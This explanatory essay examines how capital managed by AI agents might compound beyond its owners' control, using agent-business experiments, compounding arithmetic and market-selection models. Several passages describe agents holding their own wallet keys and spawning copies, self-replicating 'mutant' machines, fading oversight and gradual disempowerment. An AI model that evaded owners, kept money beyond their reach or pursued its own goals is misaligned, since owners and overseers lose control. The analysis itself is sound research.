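# Automatic reinvestment and compounding of capital managed by AI agents

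## The argument and the arithmetic of compounding

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a bank account. When an agent manages money and reinvests the income without anyone deciding whether to spend it, the money compounds, because each year's income is added to the sum that earns the next year's. Some writers on AI risk worry that capital managed this way could grow beyond its owners' control.

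Suppose an agent runs a small online shop with $10,000 from its owner, who told it to grow the business. After a year, the shop has made a profit of $800. Nobody has asked for the money, so the agent spends $500 on extra stock and $300 on extra computing to test more advertisements. It starts the second year with $10,800 invested in the business.

The instruction is realistic, but the profit is less so far. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent received a live iPhone app, $350 to spend and the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours it had $250.50 left and no new revenue. The 15 online businesses that agents started for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* in late 2026 all show losses, from $18 to $503. Each began with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Many shops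 run by humans also lose money in their first three days. The argument about compounding concerns agents that do turn a profit.

### Who can take the money out

Agent-managed capital is money or productive assets for which an AI agent makes the day-to-day investment and spending decisions, regardless of who legally owns them. The owner is the person or legal entity with the right to withdraw or redirect the capital. How effective that right is in practice depends on where the money is held.

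The simplest place for an agent to compound capital is a person's own account. In late May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, according to The Information.

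A company or a trust puts a legal entity between the person and the money. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced a service from the business-banking firm Meow that lets an agent set up a limited liability company with its own bank account and card. Andon Labs has gone further and let agents run a shop and a café. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers. People can still own such a company, but they receive its profits only if the company distributes them. A trust can be more restrictive, since its founding document may forbid any payment for decades.

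An agent can also keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet that only it operates. Whoever holds a wallet's private key, a secret number, controls what is in it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the key itself, pays for its own computing and storage out of its earnings, holds a reserve against bad months and, once it has accumulated enough, rents more machines and starts copies of itself. The money may then have no owner in the sense above, or only someone with a legal claim and no way to act on it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rightly questions whether this is independence, because although the wallet lets the agent transact without human approval, whoever runs its servers can still switch it off. But switching it off does not recover the money if nobody else has the key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends that agents hold delegated authority,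 with spending caps, approval thresholds and emergency revocation, which would make a wallet work much more like the Robinhood account.

### Growth and attention

A payout is income that leaves the managed pot for a person to spend or give away. The reinvestment rate is the share of net income that goes back into the pot instead of being paid out. Net income excludes the cost of the computing that the shop needs to stay at its present size, so only computing beyond that counts as reinvestment. Owner attention is the time owners spend making and reviewing decisions about their capital, and it is easiest to count in hours per year.

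If nobody adds new money, capital grows at a rate that depends on two numbers:

growth rate = reinvestment rate × return

With an 8% return and half the income paid out, capital grows 4% a year and multiplies by 1.04³⁰, or about 3.2, over 30 years. With full reinvestment, it multiplies by 1.08³⁰, or about 10.1. The table is based on a constant 8% return and an assumed 2% annual growth in owner attention, so an owner who spends 10 hours on the capital in the first year spends about 18 hours a year after 30 years.

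| Reinvestment rate | Growth per year | Capital after 30 years (start = 1) | Total paid out over 30 years | Capital per hour of attention (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 10.1 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 2% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Capital grows faster than attention whenever the reinvestment rate times the return exceeds the growth rate of attention. In this example, the two grow at the same rate when 25% of returns are reinvested. Above that, each hour of attention has to cover more money every year. With full reinvestment, an hour covers about 5.6 times as much money at the end of the period as at the start.

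The ratio of 5.6 matters only if the capital gets more complicated as it grows, as the shop's would if the agent opened ten more shops in ten more countries. An owner needs no more time to check a $1 million account holding five funds than a $100,000 account holding the same five.

### Five premises

The arithmetic alone is no cause for worry. The worry needs five claims, and they are of quite different kinds:

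1. Agents reinvest by default.
2. Returns stay positive as the capital grows.
3. Owner attention does not keep pace with the capital.
4. Competition favours the agents that accumulate most.
5. Capital that nobody attends to stops serving its owners.

Any of these can be false while the others hold.

The claim that agents will reinvest by default rests mostly on the goals people give them. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* listing advertises companies in which an agent works autonomously to maximize revenue and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic told an agent running a vending machine to generate profits and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, ranks models by their final bank balance, so any money paid to an owner during the year would count against the model. An agent with a goal like these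 has no reason to ask whether its owner would rather spend the money.

But the default to reinvest comes from the agent's instructions, which an owner can change in a sentence. Even *Self-Sovereign Agent* includes a version in which each copy of the agent sends part of its surplus to a wallet shared with the developer once its own balance passes a threshold. Some instructions also have an end point, unlike an instruction simply to grow capital. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. That is the same tenfold growth that takes 30 years at 8%, but the agent's task is finished once it reaches $1 million.

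The argument needs returns that stay above the growth of attention for decades, not just positive returns. Suppose the shop can sell only so many goods, and its profit stays at $800 a year however much stock the agent buys. Full reinvestment then adds $800 a year to the capital, which after 30 years has multiplied by 3.4 instead of 10.1. The return is still positive but has dropped below 2.5%, and before year 40 it falls below 2%, the rate at which attention grows.

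Hadfield and Koh give a reason to think that companies run by AI agents might grow larger than ordinary firms. Economists have long explained the limited size of firms by the difficulty of coordinating people, passing on what they know and keeping them from shirking. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. Their work also generates data that can improve them. But a company's growth is also limited from outside, by the number of people who want its goods and by rivals who can rent the same model and copy the business. Scott Alexander imagined in a 2016 essay a whole economy of automated companies trading among themselves, and whether that could free them from such limits is a separate and harder question.

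An owner's attention may lag behind what an agent does. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how oversight might fade: people check an agent's output carefully at first, go months or years without having to correct anything, and then drop the checks to save money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI labour may become too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee at all, and that companies that insist on close oversight may lose to those that don't. Notifying the owner of every trade does not help much, because it adds messages without adding time to read them.

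Owners can buy attention, however. Suppose an owner spends 0.1% of the capital each year on outside reviewers, which lowers the return from 8% to 7.9%. Over 30 years, the capital and the review budget both multiply by 9.8, while the capital would have multiplied by 10.1 without the reviewers. That is cheap for a large fortune, but on the shop's $10,000 it buys only $10 of reviewing in the first year. Hard limits, such as a cap on any single payment, need very little attention once someone has set them. Neither remedy works if the reviewers cannot follow what the agent is doing. This problem is part of Kulveit and colleagues' claim, and more money does not obviously solve it.

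Two funds start with equal capital and both earn 8% a year. One reinvests all its earnings and the other pays out half. After 30 years, the first holds 76% of their combined capital, without having done anything to the second. Formal models of market selection, the process by which wealth shifts towards investors whose rules make their capital grow faster, attach many conditions to this result.

Pueyo (2018) makes the boldest version of the claim in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. Retained earnings usually means the profits a company has accumulated rather than distributed to shareholders, but Pueyo uses the term for the amount kept in a given period. For all firms together, that amount is output minus wages, depreciation, taxes, and the dividends and interest paid to households. Firms use retained earnings to grow, so selection should favour firms that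 retain more, which creates pressure to reduce each of the subtracted amounts. Pueyo concludes that firms paying profits to households would probably lose out to firms that have no effective owners or are owned only by other firms. Pueyo compares people living on dividends to parasites on organisms far more capable than themselves, and thinks this position is unlikely to last.

Pueyo calls this a thought experiment and sets it in a world where technology is close to its ceiling and markets face almost no political limits. Outside that world, shareholders can vote out a board that never pays dividends. Paying a dividend also doesn't reduce the economy's total capital if the household that receives it buys shares in another company. A firm that keeps all its profits may well waste them.

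A model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, reaches an equally bleak result through a different mechanism. In it, AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one. If buyers cannot perfectly tell mutants from well-behaved machines, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. The result would not follow if inspection could perfectly distinguish the two.

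The worry depends on the premise that **unattended capital stops serving its owners**, which the other four premises do not imply. All four could be true of a retirement account that still serves its owner. An agent reinvests every dividend, the returns hold up, the saver never looks, and the account outgrows those of more cautious neighbours. At 65 the saver logs in and withdraws the money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority, and that dependence on a system need not end in disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

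Something further has to happen to the retirement account, then. The agent might pursue a goal other than the saver's, the right to withdraw might stop working, or the saver might never learn that there is anything to object to. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises a gentler possibility in its discussion of "A-corps", companies that AI systems run and people own. An owner would normally refuse to let an agent spend the company's assets on goals of its own. If the company was doing well, though, the owner might rationally permit the agent to spend some of the assets this way as a "salary".

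Capital can also stop benefiting its owner without compounding. Because the Bottleneck Labs agent had few ways to advertise, it set up a $99.50 campaign that paid testers to install the app and encouraged them to buy it. The campaign raised the user count but didn't help the business, and it used more than a quarter of the money in less than a day.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, and may get richer, while their share of economic influence falls. Wages fall towards zero as a share of the economy, but people still draw income from capital they own or from the state. Growth looks excellent by the usual measures, which can hide the fact that more and more economic activity has nothing to do with what people want.

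Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is still nominally wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because people have become minor customers. Finance might become too fast and complicated for anyone to make informed decisions or regulate it.

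Compounding bears most directly on relative disempowerment. Suppose people manage 95% of all capital themselves and it grows 4% a year, while agents manage the other 5% and it grows 8%. After 30 years, the capital that people manage has more than tripled, but its share has fallen to 86%. The two shares become equal after about 78 years. Nobody becomes poorer at any point. Absolute disempowerment would require something more, such as a fixed supply of land or energy for which the larger pool of capital can outbid the smaller.

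Those shares, however, measure the capital that agents manage, and people may own all of it. On the benign reading, automatic reinvestment is saving that the owner wants. An owner who lets the agent reinvest everything for 30 years and then starts taking the income receives about 80% of the original sum each year, ten times the income at the start. An owner who reinvests half the income receives 2.2 times the original capital over the 30 years, only slightly less than the 2.4 times received by an owner who withdraws all of it, and ends with more than three times as much capital as that owner.

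Kulveit and colleagues list capital ownership among the ways people might keep benefiting from growth, but they also cite Beren Millidge's warning that it may not preserve power. The example is the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. *How to Count AIs* answers the worry about disempowerment by asking, "Compared to what?" It argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere, and that people can at least draw them from a company with human owners. For other losses of influence, it argues that the remedy is political, since people will still vote and legislate.

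The same financial records can support both a benign and a worrying interpretation. Two funds with an 8% return and no payouts in 30 years look identical on paper, even if one owner is saving for old age and the other can no longer access the account. This is a problem for proposals to use reinvestment rates as a warning sign, because the difference becomes visible only when somebody tries to make a withdrawal.

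## Models of which investors end up with the wealth

The premise that competition favours the agents that accumulate most is a claim about market selection, which economists have debated since about 1950. Their models give exact conditions under which an investor's share of total wealth grows.

The idea began as a defence of the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits. Critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do so. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman replied that managers don't have to work out how, because firms that get it wrong will lose money and shrink. Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business whose behaviour happens to fit profit maximisation "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". Alchian, more cautiously, thought a firm only had to do better than its rivals. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the same reasoning to the stock market,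 where better forecasters should grow rich and move prices towards their true values.

Blume and Easley (2008) trace this history in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* and note that for a long time nobody tested the argument formally. They began doing so in 1981.

### Wealth in a two-state market

Their simplest example has two possible events, A and B, and A happens with the same probability ρ in every period. One asset pays $1 if A happens, and another pays $1 if B happens. Each investor consumes a fraction 1−β of their wealth and invests the remaining β. Investor i thinks the probability of A is ρᵢ, so they put a share ρᵢ of their investment into the first asset and the rest into the second.

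The price of the first asset then equals the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Everyone pays the same price, so it cancels out of the ratio of i's wealth to j's. That ratio is multiplied by ρᵢ/ρⱼ if A happens and by (1−ρᵢ)/(1−ρⱼ) if B happens.

Suppose two investors with equal wealth bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One correctly gives heads a 50% chance, and the other gives it 60%. An asset that pays $1 on heads initially costs $0.55. After the first toss, the optimist holds 54.5% of the wealth if the coin lands heads, and the accurate investor holds 55.6% if it lands tails. The accurate investor therefore gains slightly more from tails than the optimist gains from heads, and the difference compounds. The accurate investor typically holds about 89% of the wealth after 100 tosses and 99% after about 225, when the price is close to $0.50.

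Investors can also differ in β, the share of wealth they keep invested. The wealth ratio then changes by a further factor of βᵢ/βⱼ every period. Taking logarithms and averaging over many periods gives each investor a single number, the survival index:

s = log β − I

where I = ρ log(ρ/ρᵢ) + (1−ρ) log((1−ρ)/(1−ρᵢ))

*I* measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth, and is zero when they are correct. The logarithm of the ratio of two investors' wealth grows each period, on average, by the difference between their indices, so the share of wealth held by any investor whose index is below the highest shrinks toward zero.

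Patience can therefore outweigh accuracy. An investor with β = 0.99 and a belief error of I = 0.01 has an index of about −0.020, which beats the −0.030 or so of an investor with β = 0.97 and perfect beliefs. An error of 0.01 is as large as believing that a fair coin lands heads 57% of the time. The patient investor wins slowly, needing about 210 periods to go from half of the wealth to 90% of it. Prices eventually reflect the beliefs of the investor with the highest index, and in this example those beliefs are wrong. Cootner's hope that selection corrects prices therefore fails whenever a mistaken investor is patient enough to win.

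An agent that never pays anything out keeps β at 1, so its log β is zero. Blume and Easley's theorem requires β below 1, but the wealth-ratio calculation also works for a fixed rule like this one. Against a perfectly informed investor who spends 3% of their wealth each period, the agent ends up with nearly all the wealth as long as its I stays below about 0.0305. It could believe that a fair coin lands heads 62% of the time and still meet that condition. In this model, an agent can displace human investors even if it invests slightly worse than they do, provided it spends less.

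### Incomplete markets and growing economies

The theorem needs two conditions that real economies do not meet. Markets must be complete, meaning investors can bet on or insure against every possible event. Total resources must also stay within fixed bounds.

Blume and Easley give an example of an incomplete market in which two investors can buy only one asset. One knows that it will double their money each period, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and by the tenth period the well-informed investor has only 2.5% of the pair's combined wealth. With a second asset, the informed investor could bet against the optimist and would end up with the wealth, as in the usual result. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it matters for agents that reinvest everything because the optimist ends up richer by saving more.

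In a growing economy, the index needs another term. Let g be the growth rate of total resources, and let γ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value to an investor as they get richer. Apart from a term that is the same for everyone, the index becomes

s = log β − I − γg

An investor with a high γ who expects to be richer later sees less reason to save now. Suppose the economy grows 2% a period. If the patient investor from the earlier example has γ = 3 and the impatient one has γ = 1, their indices become −0.080 and −0.050, and the impatient investor now ends up with the wealth.

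*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) similarly concludes that survival depends on accuracy, patience and risk aversion together. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, adds learning from public information and finds that an investor who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

The correction for growth applies to people who choose how much to consume. An agent with a standing instruction to reinvest everything keeps β at 1 however rich its owner becomes, so growth does not lead it to spend more.

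### How many years it takes

None of these theorems sets a date, but the timing is easy to work out if growth rates stay constant. Suppose one group has 1% of all wealth and the rest of the economy has 99%. To reach half, the group must raise the ratio between the two from 1:99 to 1:1, a 99-fold increase. If its wealth grows 8% a year and everyone else's grows 4%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.08/1.04 each year:

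years = log 99 / log(1.08/1.04) ≈ 122

The table gives the number of years until the faster group holds half of all wealth.

| Starting share | 5% growth against 4% | 8% against 4% | 30% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 962 | 244 | 55 |
| 1% | 480 | 122 | 28 |
| 5% | 308 | 78 | 18 |

The faster-growing group takes as long to go from half of the wealth to 99% as it does to go from 1% to half. If it grows at 8% a year and the other group at 4%, a single year in which it loses half its capital sets it back about 18 years.

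The difference in growth rates matters far more than the starting share. One extra percentage point of growth takes centuries to matter, and wars, taxes and changes of law would probably intervene in that time. The 28-year case is short enough to worry people alive today, but it requires capital to grow about 1,500-fold. Trammell points out that as long as capital and labour complement each other, accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, so growth at 30% a year would need a very different economy.

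### The Kelly rule and funds that reinvest

An investor with correct beliefs can still lose by betting too much. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds. Staking everything on heads gives the highest expected wealth, but the first tails leaves the investor with nothing. Staking half of current wealth each time raises expected wealth by 10% a toss, but typical wealth shrinks by about 3%, because a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original sum. Long-run growth is fastest, at about 2% a toss, when the investor stakes 20% of current wealth.

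The Kelly rule, which John Kelly introduced in 1956, gives this answer by dividing the money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails is equivalent to staking 20% on heads, because the other 40% on heads cancels the 40% on tails. Each investor in the two-state market follows this rule using their own beliefs about the probabilities.

Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, reviews models in which investors' own trades set the prices. An investor who follows the Kelly rule with correct probabilities keeps a positive share of the wealth forever, whatever strategies the others use. Because everyone in these models reinvests all their payoffs, the result concerns how investors divide their money among assets and doesn't support reinvesting more. Blume and Easley consider both how much investors save and how they divide it. In their model of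 fixed rules, an investor with the highest savings rate and the correct probabilities has the fastest expected growth in wealth share, and if nobody else matches that growth, that investor ends up with all the wealth.

Blume and Easley also show that, for any fixed number of investors, the share of wealth held by reckless investors eventually falls to zero. This contradicts some economists' earlier suggestion that reckless investors survive as a group because a few of them make enough to offset the losses of the rest. Very large gains by a few AI trading agents are therefore weak evidence that their strategy will last.

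In 2011, the economist Robin Hanson used these results to make a forecast in *Dreamtime Finance*, on Overcoming Bias. He predicted that either the world will coordinate to block funds that follow something close to the Kelly rule and reinvest most of their gains, or such funds will come to dominate financial prices. He expects that interest rates would then fall a long way, and that booms and crashes would become milder. Lower interest rates would give businesses and governments more reason to care about the distant future, which Hanson welcomes.

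According to Hanson, a century of large financial markets has not been nearly long enough for investors who use Kelly methods to end up with most of the wealth. Some successful investors, including Warren Buffett, reportedly use these methods already. The main obstacle is that funds may be unable or unwilling to keep reinvesting, partly because courts refuse to enforce many very long-term arrangements. AI agents would make unwillingness less of a problem, since an agent can follow an instruction to reinvest for as long as somebody runs it, but they don't change what courts will enforce.

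Hanson also wondered how long a fund of Buffett's size would take to dominate prices. Based on the table, a fund with 0.01% of all wealth would take about 244 years at 8% growth against 4%, and nearly a thousand at 5% against 4%. A forecast over such long periods is hard to test, and the absence of dominant funds today is only weak evidence against it.

### Why patient investors don't already own the world

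Christiano's 2014 essay *Machine intelligence and capital* starts from a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. People who care mostly about the future reinvest and everyone else spends, so nearly all resources eventually serve very patient values. From then on, each owner's share stays fixed. Patient investors have already had plenty of time to accumulate most of the wealth, so the model implies that savings rates should now be close to 100%, which they plainly are not.

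Christiano gives four reasons why the model fails and argues that advanced AI could reverse each of them.

| Why patient fortunes fade today | What could change with advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Children do not reliably share their parents' values. | Owners could set the values of new AI systems directly. |
| Most income goes to wages, so 1% of the world's capital earns only about 0.3% of world output. | Whoever owns 1% of the machines also receives 1% of the income from machine labour. |
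| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. | AI systems might gain political representation and resist redistribution. |
| Owners die, and their successors manage the money differently. | An AI manager could share its predecessor's values exactly and stay in place indefinitely. |

The last reversal is closest to present-day agents. A trust meant to carry out its founder's wishes for 200 years currently needs a chain of human trustees, each with their own ideas. The second reversal depends on machines replacing most human labour, and the third on a political change that nobody can forecast from economics.

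Christiano thinks owners will "probably, eventually" be able to determine what AI systems value. If they can, wealth will continue to serve the owners' wishes, and today's distribution of influence will become very hard to change. If they cannot, the AI systems managing the wealth could preserve values that no person holds, which Christiano finds the most troubling possibility.

Random losses don't restore the old pattern. If accidents destroy 1% of all wealth each year, they lower everyone's growth equally. If the losses become other people's gains, a large owner can arrange to receive a proportionate share of those gains. Christiano calls the whole scenario plausible but "very far from certain".

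### Firms that pay out too much to last

Firms can also go bankrupt, which the investor models leave out. In the usual version of the selection argument, an inefficient firm makes losses, cannot fund itself from retained earnings and fails to attract investors. Sidney Winter tried to make this precise in 1971 with a model of how firms innovate, grow and fail. In a later model by Blume and Easley, firms invest out of retained earnings and only profit-maximising firms survive, but the resulting economy is inefficient.

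Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion about survival. Their firm has uncertain earnings and closes when its capital reaches zero. They count only money that leaves the firm as profit. They rejected total discounted earnings as a definition because a firm that maximised those would never pay its investors anything. An agent asked to finish the year with the highest possible bank balance, as in *Vending-Bench 2*, has a goal much closer to the definition they rejected.

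A firm that maximises its expected discounted dividends should keep its earnings while its capital is low. Each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before, so at some level a dollar becomes worth more to the investors than to the firm. The firm pays out everything above that level, so its reserves never grow beyond a fixed size. A long enough run of losses will wipe them out, and with probability 1 such a run eventually occurs and the firm fails.

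Firms that pay out less can survive forever. In the simplest case, where average earnings stay the same however much capital the firm holds,

chance of surviving forever = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / v)

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting capital and v is the variance of yearly earnings. Take the online shop with $10,000 of capital and average earnings of $800 a year, and suppose that its earnings have a standard deviation of $2,000. If it pays out nothing, its chance of lasting forever is 98%. Paying out $400 a year reduces this to 86%, and paying out $600 reduces it to 63%. At $800 the chance is zero.

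This partly supports Pueyo's claim that selection favours firms that retain more, but for a different reason. In this model, retained earnings insure firms against bad years and don't speed up growth. The model doesn't support the idea that payouts must disappear, since a shop that sends its owner half of its earnings forever still has good odds.

Dutta and Radner show that investors will often fund a firm that holds back money. Suppose that investors accept any firm whose payouts have a present value of at least $1.10 per dollar invested, and a good firm could offer $1.30. Its manager can keep larger reserves than the investors would like and still meet their minimum. When new firms enter every year, the dividend maximisers keep failing while some of the others never do, so after a long time hardly any surviving firms are maximisers.

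The result fails if anyone can copy the best firm instantly and without limit, because no investor would then accept less than the maximum return and only the dividend maximisers would get funded. This exception matters more for software than for factories, but any delay in copying, however short, restores the original result. An AI agent takes minutes to copy, but its customers, licences and reputation take much longer, so among businesses run by agents, those with excess reserves probably still survive. Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers, which could stop a manager from piling up assets if they were cheap enough.

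### Serving people or becoming self-reliant

All of these models leave out the possibility that people reward the agents that serve them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models this possibility. It divides AI systems into lineages, which are families of copies that share a policy, such as a model family. Each copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to make more copies.

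Occasionally a shock, such as a hardware failure or a flaw in the shared weights, hits every copy at once. People then help some copies recover. The probability that they help a given copy is s if it has served them and 1−s if it has not. Lo and Zhao define targeting as r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.

If people help at random, selection eliminates service. Service may make the human population better off and better able to support AI, but every lineage shares that benefit, including those that contributed nothing. If people also give rewards in normal times worth a fraction B of a copy's usual output, and rB is at least c, selection favours copies that always serve. Between these extremes, service works as insurance, with a net loss in ordinary times and a benefit after a shock, so the most successful lineages serve people part of the time.

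A lineage can also insure itself by investing in its own ability to recover. Let ζ be the amount of recovery capacity that one unit of investment buys, and let h be the amount of help a copy receives when people choose to help it. Without normal-time rewards, and provided that shocks are no more likely than c, selection favours service when

ζ < rh/c

and favours self-reliance when ζ is larger. With 95% accurate targeting, c = 0.10 and h = 1, the threshold is 9. If shocks come in 5% of periods, a lineage just below the threshold has about 45% of its copies serving people, at a cost of about 4.5% of its resources. Just above it, the lineage spends the same 4.5% on protecting itself and none on people. The switch is this sudden because Lo and Zhao assume that every unit of investment is equally productive. With diminishing returns, some lineages would do both.

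Growth alone can have the same effect. If people can offer only a fixed total amount of help, each copy receives less as the number of copies rises. If the population can keep growing without any help, service eventually disappears permanently, even if people judge as accurately as before.

Lo and Zhao present no data on actual AI systems, and a service to people isn't quite the same as a payout, but the two are similar enough for the comparison to be useful. A payout also uses resources that the agent could have used to grow, and paying out survives selection only if it brings the agent something in return. An agent that depends on its owner for new capital after a bad year has more to gain from paying out than one with large reserves of its own.

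### What varies and what gets copied

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that AI agents will meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. Companies will give their agents different constraints, and an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. Companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones. A new generation of agents could take minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

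Variation is less certain among agents that manage money. Two agents that run on the same model with the same instructions tend to place the same bets, and if they do, their relative wealth never changes. Selection can then act only on differences in instructions and owners, and an owner can rewrite an instruction at any time.

Blume and Easley left imitation out of their models, partly because they expected investors in developed financial markets to learn from each other far more slowly than they trade. With AI agents, copying could instead spread strategies faster than trading shifts wealth between them. A strategy whose wealth grows 8% a year while all other wealth grows 4% takes 122 years to go from 1% of total wealth to half, whereas a developer can give that strategy to every customer in an afternoon.

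Which agent designs spread depends on who decides to copy them. If customers choose among agents, developers have a reason to copy the ones customers like, and many customers presumably like receiving money. A developer who chooses designs by their final bank balance will copy the ones that pay out least. The agent in *Self-Sovereign Agent* starts copies of itself once it has accumulated enough, which ties copying directly to accumulation. Theories of market selection describe that agent better than they describe an agent sold by subscription.

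Owners can also select for payouts by moving money to agents that pay out more. Suppose an owner has two agents that both earn 8% a year. The first reinvests everything, so its capital grows 8% a year. The second pays out half, so its capital grows 4%. If the owner moves no money between them, the first agent ends up managing nearly all of it. If the owner moves more than 3.7% of the first agent's capital to the second every year, the second ends up with nearly all of it. These transfers cost little, and the owner only has to remember to make them and still be able to withdraw the money.

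Lo and Zhao doubt that people will keep judging AI systems, because it takes effort and the benefits may go to everybody. When the benefit is a payout, however, it goes to the owner who did the work, so owners are much less tempted to leave the work to others.

But these transfers affect only the capital of the owners who make them. Other owners may never look at their accounts, letting their agents reinvest everything. If returns are equal, these inattentive owners' share of wealth keeps rising, however carefully the owners who want payouts choose their agents.

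## Whether an economy can grow on reinvestment alone

Agents that reinvest everything have to keep finding worthwhile investments. They could run out of these because too few people are left to buy the output, or because each extra machine earns less than the one before.

A future in which patient people own nearly everything and their agents carry out their wishes is different from one in which no human directs the capital, whoever legally owns it. Most economic models of automation can describe only the first, because they assume that people own the machines and decide how much to save.

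### Firms that sell only to each other

In the 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers are supporting families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customers include a mother driving her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm because both changes raise profits. Then a venture capital fund run by another algorithm buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every company changed in this way, the economy could keep building mines and factories that no person wanted.

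Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading and growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then argues against his own story. The first companies in history had to sell to people, the next ones could sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of sales ends with a human customer unless a closed loop forms by accident. A rich person could pay to set up such a loop but would have no reason to. Ownership works the same way. Even if funds own other funds, people put up the original money, so people are the stockholders of last resort, although he adds "is this right?" after this step.

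It is right about where the money came from, but people may no longer control the money, because a legal owner may have no practical way to change what the last fund in a long chain does. Alexander himself notes that if each of a hundred layers slightly misinterprets the goals of the layer below it, the hundredth could be doing something very strange.

He also considers an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematics research. Its influence would be limited to its share of the money, perhaps 0.1%, but that share would rise if its capital grew faster than everyone else's.

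Pueyo's thought experiment gives one reason closed loops might spread even though nobody wants them. Competition pushes wages and payouts to a minimum, so household spending shrinks until almost all remaining demand is firms' demand for investment goods. Pueyo thinks such an economy would serve no purpose, and is unsure whether it would grow quickly, since firms that each maximise their own growth may not maximise the growth of the whole economy.

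One objection is that industries serving only themselves tend to collapse. Companies automate production to serve consumers more cheaply, so automating the consumers too would remove the reason to automate. In the past, when part of an economy stopped responding to its final buyers, people called it a bubble. On this view, small groups of industries that sell only to each other would fail one at a time, long before they could join into a self-sustaining economy.

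A loop of steel and robots needs no new buyers if it physically produces more than it uses up, so the comparison with bubbles is only partly right. People buy into a bubble because they expect somebody else to pay more later, and the price falls when new buyers stop arriving.

### Von Neumann's growth model

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, by the mathematician John von Neumann (1945), works out when an economy can grow on reinvestment alone. In his model, producers make goods out of other goods. Each production process has a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. Labour and natural resources are available without limit, and producers reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life.

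Suppose that in Alexander's two-company example, a robot produces 12.1 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out, and turning 10 tonnes of steel into a new robot also takes a year. An economy that starts with 100 robots and 1,100 tonnes of steel has 110 robots and 1,210 tonnes a year later, so both have grown by 10%. If a robot trades for 11 tonnes of steel, both companies also earn a 10% return.

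Von Neumann proved that the growth rate of such an economy always equals its interest rate, and that the available technology determines both. The rate can be negative. If each robot produced only 9 tonnes before wearing out, the loop would shrink by about 5% a year, however much the companies reinvested. An industry that serves only itself can therefore last if it makes more of its own inputs than it uses up. Otherwise, it needs outside support.

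Growth without consumers is therefore logically coherent. Workers in the original model eat, but their food is an input, like fuel, and *Introducing Formalism in Economics* likens them to draft animals. If robots replaced the workers, the model would no longer include food. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, quote a description of the people who receive the interest as "mere investing machines".

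This economy can still grow if owners spend some of their profits, but it grows more slowly. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes how Michio Morishima extended the model in 1960 to include such spending. If the owners of the steel and robot companies spent half of each year's surplus on themselves, the loop would grow 5% a year instead of 10%.

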